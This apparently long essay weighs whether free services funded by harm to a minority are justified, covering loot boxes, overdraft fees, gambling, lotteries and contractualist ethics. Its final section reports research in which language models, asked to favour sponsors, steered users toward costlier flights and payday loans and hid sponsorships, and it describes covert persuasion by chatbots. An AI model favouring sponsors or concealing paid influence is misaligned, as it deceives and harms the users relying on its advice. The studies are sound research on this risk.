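Belgium's gambling regulator declared in 2018 that selling loot boxes broke the law, but the authorities barely enforced this. When the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in 2022, 82 still sold random rewards. The survival of free games in Belgium is therefore almost no evidence that they can do without loot boxes.

The companies that obeyed did so in different ways. Electronic Arts kept selling its football game *FIFA* in Belgium but stopped selling the points that players used to buy random packs. Nintendo withdrew two free mobile games, *Animal Crossing: Pocket Camp* and *Fire Emblem Heroes*, so even Belgian players who had never spent anything on them lost access, as the industry warns would happen. But Belgium is a small market, and Nintendo may have decided that adapting the games for it wasn't worth the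 expense. A ban across Europe would have given it a much stronger reason to adapt them.

*Heroes of the Storm*, a free online battle game, stopped selling loot boxes worldwide in March 2019. Players could still buy costumes directly or win boxes by playing. Zendle surveyed 112 players just before the change and again about two months later (*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, 2019). The 15 classed as problem gamblers spent an average of $83.86 a month before the change and $48.46 after it. The 59 with no gambling problems averaged $8.47 both times.

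Multiplying Zendle's averages by the number of players in each group gives a rough estimate that total spending by the 112 players fell by 22%. By the same estimate, problem gamblers' share of that spending fell from 55% before the change to 41% afterwards. If the developer's whole revenue had followed the same pattern, it would have kept more than three-quarters of its income and depended much less on people with gambling problems.

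That is far from certain. Two or three heavy spenders could have produced most of the change in spending, and the fall among problem gamblers was statistically significant in only one of Zendle's two main tests. Zendle also excluded 91 people from the first survey because they reported spending more in a single session than in the whole month, and 58 of them had scored as problem gamblers. The game is still free, but its developer, Blizzard, had moved staff to other projects before it removed the loot boxes, so the game's survival and later decline are weak evidence about the effect of removing them.

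Blizzard published no revenue figures for the change. *Fortnite* is the best-known evidence that direct sales can pay for a free game. Its main mode sells costumes at fixed prices, and the game brought in more than $9 billion in 2018 and 2019 combined, according to documents from developer Epic Games's lawsuit against Apple. Few games are that popular, and fixed prices didn't make all of its sales harmless. In 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million over allegations that it had tricked players into unwanted purchases.

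All these cases concern services that already existed, so comparing them before and after a ban can't count the games that the ban stopped companies from making. It would also miss a better-designed game that succeeded because its rivals could no longer sell loot boxes.

### Why one firm may be unable to stop alone

A bank might want to give up overdraft fees but be unable to afford to while its rivals keep charging them. Suppose the imaginary bank with 1,000 customers replaces its fees with a charge of $5 a month. A careful customer who used to pay $14 a year would now pay $60, and could get the old price back by switching to a rival that still charges overdraft fees.

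Frequent overdrafters would save $465 a year by staying, and those at other banks could save as much by joining. But people who don't expect to overdraw will choose a free account over one that costs $5 a month. The overdrafters who join may also be expensive to serve. In 2007, banks lost an average of $310 on each account they closed because of unpaid overdrafts. The reformed bank could end up with fewer careful customers and more unpaid debts.

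In *Who Pays the Price?*, a response to Dlugosz and colleagues' paper of the same name, Palmer (2022) describes overdraft fees as a "shrouded" feature of a "sticky" product, meaning that customers overlook the fee when they choose a bank and rarely switch later. Palmer thinks this makes the problem hard to fix through competition, the remedy Dlugosz and colleagues prefer.

If every bank has to give up the fees, none can use that revenue to offer cheaper accounts than the others, so careful customers gain nothing by leaving. Such a rule helps the banks more than it helps the poor. Some people would still go without an account because of a $5 monthly charge, as some apparently did under the old state ceilings.

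A gambling firm that acts alone may not reduce the harm, because a customer it refuses for losing too much can open an account with a competitor in minutes. A national rule would cover the competitor, but not websites abroad. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study* reports an experiment in which 73% of online gamblers said they wouldn't move their spending to unlicensed operators, while 8.5% consistently did so. The sample included an unusually high proportion of problem gamblers, so the figures for all gamblers may differ. If those who leave are mostly problem gamblers, a rule could reduce licensed companies' harmful revenue by more than it reduces the harm.

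Competition doesn't always stop companies from giving up harmful revenue. Capital One and Citibank dropped their overdraft fees without a rule requiring it, and other large banks then cut theirs. The National Consumer Law Center attributes many of those cuts to pressure from regulators. BMO partly reversed its cuts after the repeal, which fits that explanation.

A firm that says competition forces it to charge harmful fees has good reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too. Yet when the CFPB issued a rule capping such fees, the American Bankers Association and other trade groups sued to stop it. They may have sincerely believed that poor people would lose their accounts under a cap, and Dlugosz and colleagues' results give that fear some support. But a bank that backed the lawsuit can't also say it would have given up the fees if its competitors had done the same.

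## Can benefits to many justify serious harm to a few?

When four American states limited overdraft fees, some poor households apparently went without bank accounts as a result. In such a case, the first four premises of the argument from access may all be true, but the defender still needs the fifth, that the benefit of access is great enough to excuse the harm.

### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians think the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. Suppose a free app gives a million users $20 worth of enjoyment each in a year, while another thousand users each lose $15,000. The gains come to $20 million and the losses to $15 million, so the app does more good than harm. If each of the thousand lost $25,000 instead, the losses would come to $25 million and outweigh the gains.

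If a thousand users gain for every one who is harmed, the app passes as long as the average loss is less than a thousand times the average gain. Nobody can measure either figure that precisely. The $20 estimate of the average gain may be far too high, because users without this app could switch to a similar one and would lose only the difference in value. If that difference is $2, the app fails when the average loss exceeds $2,000.

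Dollar totals also understate the harm. Losing $15,000 probably hurts a cleaner much more than 750 times as much as losing $20, because the larger loss takes the money she needs for rent and food. Utilitarians agree, since they care about well-being rather than money. If each dollar of a ruinous loss counts as much as two dollars of enjoyment, the original $15 million in losses counts as $30 million, and the app's harms again outweigh its benefits. Defenders and critics can both usually find plausible numbers to support their position.

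Some people object to the method itself, because two cents' worth of fun for each of a billion users would outweigh the $15 million.

### The transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

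His reason comes from contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, so one has to compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. Missing fifteen minutes of football is not as bad as an hour of electric shocks, so Jones's complaint is stronger than any viewer's, however many viewers there are.

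Not everyone shares Scanlon's reaction. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, wrote of the appeal to common moral convictions, "I think this one fails." But anyone who would leave Jones there for the sake of the football should consider how far they would take this reasoning. The philosopher Hart points out that a theory that simply adds up burdens would let enough fleeting itches outweigh a serious harm.

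Some evidence suggests that many people dislike such results. In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness, and capping teeth came out above surgery for appendicitis. The public was outraged, and the state abandoned the ranking. But the outrage doesn't show that people agree with Scanlon, because they may only have thought the commission gave capped teeth too much weight.

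A business that depends on its customers' losses is harder to defend than the broadcaster, which doesn't need Jones to be in pain. A closer comparison would be a station that could broadcast only while the current ran through his arm, and even keen football fans might then want to switch it off.

However, refusing to add up complaints causes problems in other cases. If five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before they drown, surely the lifeguard should save the five. Yet each swimmer has an equally strong complaint, so some contractualists would toss a coin. Others reply that this treats four of the five as if they weren't there.

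Derek Parfit's examples are more difficult. In one, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for one day less than that. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, but it seems monstrous to make the million suffer instead. In another, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 without help. The help can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Comparing complaints one by one favours letting Blue live to 70, which few people would accept.

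### Which benefits are large enough to count?

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a position between the two. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. But they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Philosophers call views that fit both judgments limited aggregation.

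*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's version in steps. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they are to begin with. It counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One then adds up the claims that count and chooses the option with the larger total. Mann (2026) writes that a mild headache is so much less serious than a premature death that even a billion headaches are irrelevant.

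On this view, offering a free puzzle game can't justify causing someone's eviction, no matter how many people play it. A player who lost access would lose an evening's entertainment and could easily find another game.

Bank accounts are more important. At the imaginary bank with 1,000 customers, replacing overdraft fees with a monthly charge would save each of the 90 frequent overdrafters $465 a year and cost the other 910 about $46 each. For most of the 910, that is a nuisance, arguably too small to count beside the harm the fees do to someone with an empty account. But suppose 20 of them are so poor that the charge would make them give up their accounts. They might then have to pay to cash every paycheck and keep their savings in cash, which is serious enough to count.

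The comparison is then between 20 people and 90, rather than 910 and 90. The overdrafters would together save $41,850 a year, so going without an account would have to cost each of the 20 about $2,100 a year to outweigh that saving. The cost could be that high if lacking an account prevents someone from getting a job or renting a flat, but it isn't obvious that it would be.

Medical advice can matter even more. If a free telephone line tells a caller with chest pain to go to hospital, and the caller has no doctor to ask, the advice may save a life. That caller's claim is as strong as any gambler's. But most callers may only have colds, and their convenience shouldn't count against somebody's ruin. So anyone defending a free service should say how many people would otherwise go without something important, which is usually far fewer than the total number of users.

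Voorhoeve discusses a rule for Dutch health spending under which preventing a multitude of moderate or large harms takes priority over saving a life. The difficulty in applying such a rule is deciding which harms are serious enough to count as moderate.

Joe Horton raised a deeper objection, that limited aggregation gives inconsistent results when groups change. On some versions of the view, combining two decisions can reverse both. A company might find that access doesn't justify the harm in either of its two services considered separately, but does when they are considered together. On other versions, the losing side can start winning after both sides gain members, even though its new members are fewer and have weaker claims than the other side's. Hart replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that the problem is not fatal. The objection is a good reason to distrust limited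 aggregation in complicated cases, but not in one as simple as weighing an eviction against access to a puzzle game.

### Judging a risk before and after

Jones is already in pain when his rescuers decide what to do, whereas a company usually decides before anyone has been hurt. The company can then argue that every customer took the same small risk.

This matters because contractualists would otherwise have to ban almost everything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob lives in a city where driving gets him to work and brings food to his local shops. One morning a careful driver accidentally kills him. Bob would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and his complaint is much stronger than that of a commuter who would have to take the bus. But before he moved there, he could sensibly have accepted a tiny risk of death in return for the benefits. In 1998 Scanlon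 judged principles by how people's lives turned out, but he and most other contractualists now give at least some weight to their prospects beforehand.

The free app looks better if we judge it before anyone knows who will get into trouble. Each new user has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $15,000, which is an expected loss of $15 in return for $20 of enjoyment. Many people might accept that. But these figures are the utilitarian's totals divided by a million. When everyone faces the same odds, judging risks beforehand tends to give the same answer as adding up gains and losses, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who objects to adding them up.

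In practice, the risk of ruin varies between users. For someone who has had a gambling problem, it might be one in ten, which makes the expected loss $1,500.

Other people bear the risk and get nothing in return. The encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology and is killed by debris from a passing plane. A gambler's daughter who loses her home is in a similar position, because she never placed a bet. One answer is that Jeb, like everyone, benefits from living where people may pursue their own goals, even if this creates small risks for others. That is fairly convincing for air travel, since debris hardly ever hits anybody, but much less convincing for the daughter of a man who loses his wages every week.

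Two examples from Kamm show why it matters whether a firm knows who will be harmed. In the first, a city lets ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the second, it also forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see if braking would kill the five patients inside. The numbers are the same, but many people accept the first policy and reject the second. Asking everyone to accept slightly more dangerous streets is different from deciding to run over a particular person.

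A casino that admits strangers exposes each of them to a small risk, as the speeding ambulance does to pedestrians. Once the casino can tell from its records that a particular customer is in trouble, it is in the position of a driver who can see the pedestrian, and everyone's acceptance of a small risk no longer excuses it. The casino's choice is also much easier than the driver's, because it would lose only money by stopping, unless that money pays for something vital.

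If the casino knows that some of this month's new players will be ruined, it can't dismiss the harm by avoiding the records that would show who they are. In an example from Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred people are working in a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will give Z pneumonia. Otherwise one of the workers will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker faces only a 1% chance of injury, so beforehand each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as Z's. Yet Z should clearly disarm the mine, because otherwise somebody will be badly hurt. Knowing which players will be ruined matters mainly because the casino can then protect them without inconveniencing everyone else.

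### What consent can excuse

Jones didn't choose to have equipment fall on him, whereas gamblers place their own bets. Scanlon discusses a case that helps show how much their choice excuses. City officials have to remove hazardous waste from a site near some houses. They put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but one resident, known in later discussions as Curious, climbs over the barriers to look and damages her lungs.

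Most people think she can't blame the city. A simple explanation is that she gave up her right to complain when she ignored the warnings. Scanlon instead says that people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, and that the city gave her a good enough opportunity to stay safe. His explanation also covers people who make no decision, such as someone who forgets to collect their theatre tickets in time.

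Unlike a casino that warns its customers, the city had to move the waste and gained nothing when Curious climbed the barrier. If the city had given the same warnings but sold tickets at a gap in the barrier, and most of the money had come from a few people who returned every night and asked their friends to hold them back, hardly anyone would say that it had done enough.

Those visitors would be right to ask for help. An opportunity to choose is worth less to people who can't use it well, as the payday borrowers and social media users who valued help in stopping seemed to know. Critics of Scanlon make a similar point about Curious, who would have been safer if the city had removed the waste in secret. Contractualists reply that a principle has to suit people in general, not one unusual resident. This is a fair defense of the city, but it is a weak defense of a company that gets much of its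 revenue from people who can't stop.

British judges recently considered whether a problem gambler had validly consented to marketing and the use of his data. The case did not concern his consent to the bets themselves. The man, known as RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its conduct between 2017 and 2019, saying it had caused him to gamble and lose more. A High Court judge found that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy so much that his consent was not valid.

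The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) overturned that decision in April. The court held that a company has to show that the customer clearly signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but doesn't have to show what was in the customer's mind. It also held that the company's knowledge of the gambling problem doesn't affect consent. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2026), both the company and the data regulator had accepted that this knowledge might matter. The case now returns to the High Court.

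Companies have to be able to apply a legal test, and they can't observe a visitor's state of mind through a website. But a person can satisfy that test while unable to make a good decision. Lawyers writing in the New Law Journal note that wider duties of fairness may still apply when a company knows, or ought to know, that someone's autonomy is compromised. That seems right morally too. Even if consent allows a company to take a customer's money, it may not allow the company to exploit a weakness it knows about.

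### How can a deal be worse than no deal?

Some people pay an unfair price and are still better off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The seller takes unfair advantage of her, but she would much rather pay than die.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer saw a puzzle here. Suppose the seller had every right to stay at home that day, and the hiker would have died if he had. By going into the desert and charging her $1,000, he made them both better off, with her agreement. It seems strange that this could be worse than doing nothing for her.

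According to the nonworseness claim, which underlies the puzzle, dealing with someone can't be worse than leaving them alone if one has a right to leave them alone, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers. Most writers on exploitation doubt this. One can object that the hiker is worse off than if she had paid a fair price, and that the seller's extra profit came from her. One can also accept the claim and conclude that doing nothing for her would have been worse than it seems.

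Payday lenders who argue that an expensive loan is better than none are in much the same position as the water seller. If they are right about the facts, the puzzle supports their case, because a bank that never lends to poor people does even less for those people. It doesn't support the case of a casino whose customer is ruined, because he would have been better off staying away, and his family suffers too.

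Consent may matter more than the price. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many of the deals philosophers call exploitative aren't wrong at all if people validly consent to them. On that view, a critic of payday lending should ask whether borrowers can validly consent to the fees instead of objecting to the fees themselves, which would make self-control central to the case. But the hiker fully understands the offer and has no problem with self-control, and most people still think the seller behaves badly.

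John Locke thought a merchant could charge the highest price the market would pay, even in a town close to famine, as long as buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. By that standard, a game that sells every player the same overpriced costume is easier to defend than one that times its offers for when a particular player is desperate.

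In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) argues that a deal can be wrong even though outsiders shouldn't prevent it. On this view, someone could condemn a payday lender and still oppose a ban that would leave borrowers worse off. The argument doesn't rule out a price cap. A cap may get borrowers the same loan for less if the lender has no competitors and could still profit at a lower price, but it may leave them with no loan if competition has already pushed prices down to the lender's costs.

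### Lotteries and who pays for whom

On Voorhoeve's principle, a person who starts out worse off has a stronger claim. A cross-subsidy is therefore easiest to defend when rich people pay for poor people, as when business-class passengers subsidize economy fares, and hardest to defend when vulnerable people pay for comfortable ones. Free games would fit the first case if their biggest spenders were mostly wealthy, but spending on loot boxes hardly rises with earnings.

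The people who pay the most into a lottery for public causes may not be the ones who benefit most. Most players lose only small amounts, very little of the money in Britain comes from problem gamblers, and the causes are usually good. Georgia has run a lottery since 1993 and spends the proceeds on pre-school classes and HOPE scholarships, which go to students with good grades. In 2002 the economists Ross Rubenstein and Benjamin Scafidi found that poorer and non-white households tended to buy more tickets and receive less in return than richer and white households. The difference in benefits was clearest for the scholarships, probably because children from richer families are more likely to have the grades and to go to college.

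A cleaner who spends $10 a week on tickets spends $520 a year. If a quarter of that goes to scholarships, she contributes $130 a year, and it takes about 38 people like her to fund one $5,000 scholarship. That scholarship may go to a dentist's son who would have gone to college anyway.

The state could improve this without changing the lottery, by spending the money on nursery places in poor districts or by giving scholarships only to students who need them. The same people would still buy the tickets, but the money would do more for those with stronger claims. Unlike a company, a state can also pay for scholarships out of taxes, so it is harder for a state to show that no better source of money exists.

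Transferring money from rich to poor doesn't excuse every harm, though. A surgeon who loses her savings and her marriage because of gambling is seriously harmed, even if her losses pay for a free clinic. Rich people can usually afford to lose more, but they can also be unable to stop gambling.

### Do the people who benefit owe anything?

The dentist's son has done nothing wrong by accepting his scholarship. Whether he owes the cleaner anything depends on whether people who gain from someone else's misconduct owe something to its victims, which is disputed.

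In *Exploitation and Joint Action*, Malmqvist and Szigeti imagine an elderly man who hires a migrant woman to do his housework. She needs the job badly, so he pays her very little. They then describe three versions of the man's son. The first receives a share of the savings as a gift and doesn't know where the money came from. The second keeps asking for money, tells his father to cut his costs and doesn't care how, and takes the money knowing that the woman's low wages made it possible. The third lives in the house, suggested hiring her, interprets for his father, and enjoys her cooking.

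Malmqvist and Szigeti regard the first son as innocent. In their view, the son who keeps asking for money is complicit, because he knowingly encourages his father to exploit her. The son who lives at home is an exploiter himself, because he and his father exploit her together.

Most people who play free games are like the innocent son. A player who knows that some heavy spenders are ruining themselves, but still campaigns against a spending cap to keep the game free, is more like the son who keeps asking for money. Someone a casino pays to recruit gamblers online is like the son at home.

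People who are to blame for a harm clearly ought to help put it right. The son at home should help compensate the woman and apologize to her, and the complicit son may have to give her the money he received. Some philosophers accept a "beneficiary pays principle", which says that even an innocent person must give up a benefit just because it came from a wrong, but others reject it. It is also unclear whether people owe compensation for harm they cause unknowingly. Free players may help a game attract whales, but it would be rather arbitrary to make them pay compensation for that.

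Even if the principle is right, a player who has had $20 worth of fun has little to give back and cannot know whose money paid for it. A more realistic duty is to accept some of the cost of protecting others. If a bank replaces overdraft fees with a $5 monthly charge, a customer who can easily afford it has little reason to complain, but one who would lose their account over it can fairly ask someone richer to pay.

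## Does advertising in AI assistants profit from harm to users?

Free access to ChatGPT has no harm to make up for unless the ads that help pay for it harm somebody. Critics fear that ads will distort the chatbot's advice, influence people who don't notice them, exploit what people reveal in private, and give the company a reason to keep users talking. Each of these possible harms needs its own dependence test, because a business could rely on one without needing the others.

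### How ChatGPT chooses and sells ads

ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. Each ad is labeled as sponsored and includes the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and at least one picture. By default, the chatbot doesn't have access to the ad below its answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. A user who wants to ask about an ad has to share it with the chatbot first.

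A separate system chooses the ad by comparing the conversation with the ad's text, the web page it links to, and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations where their product might be relevant. If personalization is on, the system can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model uses several messages to work out what the user wants and runs the auction.

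*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes this as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. As on Facebook, a lower bid can win if the ad suits the user better. Suppose a tent shop bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 3, and a bank bids $5 with a score of 2. The shop wins because its bid multiplied by its relevance is 12, while the bank's is 10. The shop pays about $3.33 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the bank's 10. Advertisers can also pay for views instead of clicks. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

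OpenAI says that five principles govern all of this:

- Mission alignment: ads exist to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads don't influence answers, and are always separate and labelled.
- Conversation privacy: advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, delete the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads.
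- Long-term value: OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The first of these is the argument from access in a single line. The other four are promises about harm.

Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought the first ads looked harmless but doubted that they would stay that way, since Google and Facebook had also started with simple ones. He noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since added formats, including Sponsored Agents, which it began testing in September. These let users who click an ad talk to an AI agent that the business pays for, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a test of larger picture ads, shown while users wait for ChatGPT to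 generate an image. OpenAI says it has so far kept every format labelled and separate from the answer.

Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei compared their official statements as of May 2026.

| Service | What the company says |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation, with a line explaining the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summary in search results |
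| Meta AI | Meta may use conversations to choose ads on its other platforms, and discloses no paid placement in the chat itself |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the service, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no product placements that the user didn't ask for |

Google's chatbot, Gemini, isn't in the table because Qiu and Mei found no official description of ads in it. But *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to develop ads for Gemini. The ads would be based on clues from several messages in a chat about what a person might buy.

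### Would a sponsor change the advice?

A chatbot clearly harms a user when it recommends a worse product because somebody paid for the recommendation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily language models would do this. They set up models from seven families as flight-booking assistants and told them that the company would like them to prioritize certain airlines, but didn't order them to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

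Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Rich customers can more easily afford the expensive flight, but they have just as much reason to want honest advice.

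In another test, the customer had already chosen a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81–94% of these conversations, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned before answering. The researchers didn't catch any model lying about prices or flight times. But when models brought up the sponsored flight, they omitted the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which had favoured the sponsor least among the leading models in the first test, omitted it at least 95% of the time.

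In the most worrying test, Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote well-known payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine of the ten suggested payday loans in at least 60% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0–1%. A chatbot company paid by such lenders could earn money from the repeat borrowers who provide three-quarters of the lenders' fees.

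All of these models favoured sponsors after the researchers asked them to. OpenAI says it doesn't ask ChatGPT to do this, since its ads run on separate systems and advertisers can't shape ChatGPT's answers. The percentages therefore show what could happen if a company put its sponsors' wishes into a model's instructions, not how often ChatGPT gives biased advice. The models tested are now about a year old.

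A company may not be able to stop its assistant from favoring sponsors just by telling it to serve only the customer. When Wu and colleagues added this instruction, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT separates ads from its text and shows them underneath, which supports OpenAI's promise about layout. But an auditor can't tell from the layout whether the text is unbiased.

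Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence helps explain why this is so hard to check:

Influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

If a chatbot would name a certain mattress in 10% of its answers about back pain without a deal with the manufacturer, but names it in 25% with one, the deal's influence is 15 percentage points. Outsiders can measure the 25% but not the 10%, because they don't have a version of the chatbot unaffected by the deal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly complains that users can't find out whether OpenAI has adjusted its answers to favour a product. Researchers could compare answers from ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, which have ads, with answers from its other plans, which don't. This would reveal a bias in one group of plans but miss a bias trained into both.

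OpenAI's revenue doesn't currently appear to depend on distorted advice. A user who clicks on a meal kit ad brings in as much money after an honest recipe as after a slanted one. But that could change, even if nobody at the company ever told the model to help a sponsor. Suppose a user asks how to stop a door squeaking. One version of the model suggests rubbing the hinge with soap, and another suggests buying a lubricant. If the company tested both versions and kept the one that brought in more revenue, it would keep the second. Like the online casino that tests a thousand small changes, it would have selected for the harm without intending it. OpenAI's principle of answer independence forbids this, provided that the company applies it to how it trains and tests models as well as to what advertisers can buy.

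### Do people notice when a chatbot is selling something?

Biased advice would do less damage if people recognized it and made allowances. Several experiments suggest that they usually don't.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a copy of ChatGPT that worked product mentions into its answers. A request for help with learning a skill might produce sensible advice that included a particular online course. The researchers gave 179 people either an ordinary chatbot, one with hidden ads, or one that put a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer containing an ad. Participants were told only that the study was about the chatbot's personality. They did writing and planning tasks with it and then rated it.

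Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people who got ads noticed that the chatbot had mentioned products or brands, but fewer realized that the mentions were ads. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". People rated answers with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than those without ads. Even with a "Sponsored" link, about half noticed no advertising. After the researchers explained what the chatbot had done, many people called it manipulative.

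Failing to notice an ad matters more if the ad changes what people do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, so people choosing freely would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share who chose one |
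|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Persuasion made a large difference, but adding labels only lowered the figure from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. Only 22% of people reported any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them without labels, and 15% did when it tried to hide the persuasion.

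It is less clear that this harmed anyone. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep their book as those who had used the search engine. When they found out about the sponsorship, about 5% changed their minds. But the sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were as good as the others. Outside the experiment, the sponsors that can afford to bid the most may be those with the highest prices or profit margins, and a customer persuaded to buy from them could pay more than necessary.

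ChatGPT's current ads are closer to the neutral list than to the persuasive chatbot, and the list didn't sell significantly more sponsored books than the search engine did. So OpenAI doesn't need unnoticed persuasion to sell ads. But the experiment suggests it could become tempting, because moving from neutral placement to persuasion multiplied sponsored choices by about 2.3, and an advertiser that pays for results would pay more for a chatbot that produced them. The company would gain nothing by hiding the persuasion, since the labelled chatbot sold more sponsored books than the secretive one, presumably because the secretive one had to hold back to avoid being noticed.

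This makes Sponsored Agents worth watching, even though someone who clicks an ad and starts talking to a shop's agent knows who is paying for it, which meets the usual standard of honesty in advertising. Salvi and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, and most still chose a promoted one.

Advertisers may also push for ads in more prominent places. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 258 conversations to compare the same ad placed before the answer, at two points inside it, and after it. People tended to dislike the positions where the ad was easiest to see. When the ad was labeled, their preferences shifted toward the end of the answer, which is where ChatGPT puts its ads. OpenAI has therefore chosen a position that users mind relatively little, although advertisers get less attention there.

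Paid recommendations can also reach users through an assistant that carries no ads of its own. AI agents increasingly use outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and whoever runs the tool can include paid items in the results. The agent's model then selects what to pass on to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found signs of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected were explicitly marked as sponsored. The money goes to whoever runs the tool, so the AI company has no financial reason to tolerate the practice, though it may have to do some work to stop it.

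### What the ad system reads

People tell chatbots about their debts, marriages and symptoms. OpenAI says advertisers never receive any of this, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But OpenAI does use the conversation to choose the ad. Turning off personalization stops the system from using other chats and memories, but it still uses the current chat.

Like a social media company, OpenAI would earn nothing from a data theft, but using past chats makes its ads more valuable. Yet it doesn't initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and it lets users elsewhere turn them off, so it evidently thinks it can run an advertising business without personalizing ads.

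ChatGPT's ad revenue does depend on reading the current conversation. Without it, the system would know little more than the user's language and rough location, and the ads would lose most of their appeal. It is less clear whether this reading harms users, because ChatGPT has to read the same words to answer the question. Few people would object to an ad for a tent under an answer about camping.

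When a user clicks an ad, the click can reveal information about them to the advertiser. Suppose a furniture shop gives one set of ads the hint "moving out after a breakup" and puts a tracking code in the link. OpenAI's guide allows both hints and fixed tracking codes. When someone clicks, the shop can guess why they need a bed without seeing the chat. The guess will sometimes be wrong, because hints don't guarantee where an ad appears and OpenAI has promised to prevent very narrow targeting. The shop would sell almost as many beds with the hint "furnishing a first flat", so the business could avoid this harm too with little lost revenue.

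A more serious worry is that ads will reach people when they are vulnerable. OpenAI doesn't allow ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards meant to keep them out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts more broadly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights questions whether software can recognize sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Even a filter that blocked ads in 99% of 100 million sensitive conversations would let them into a million.

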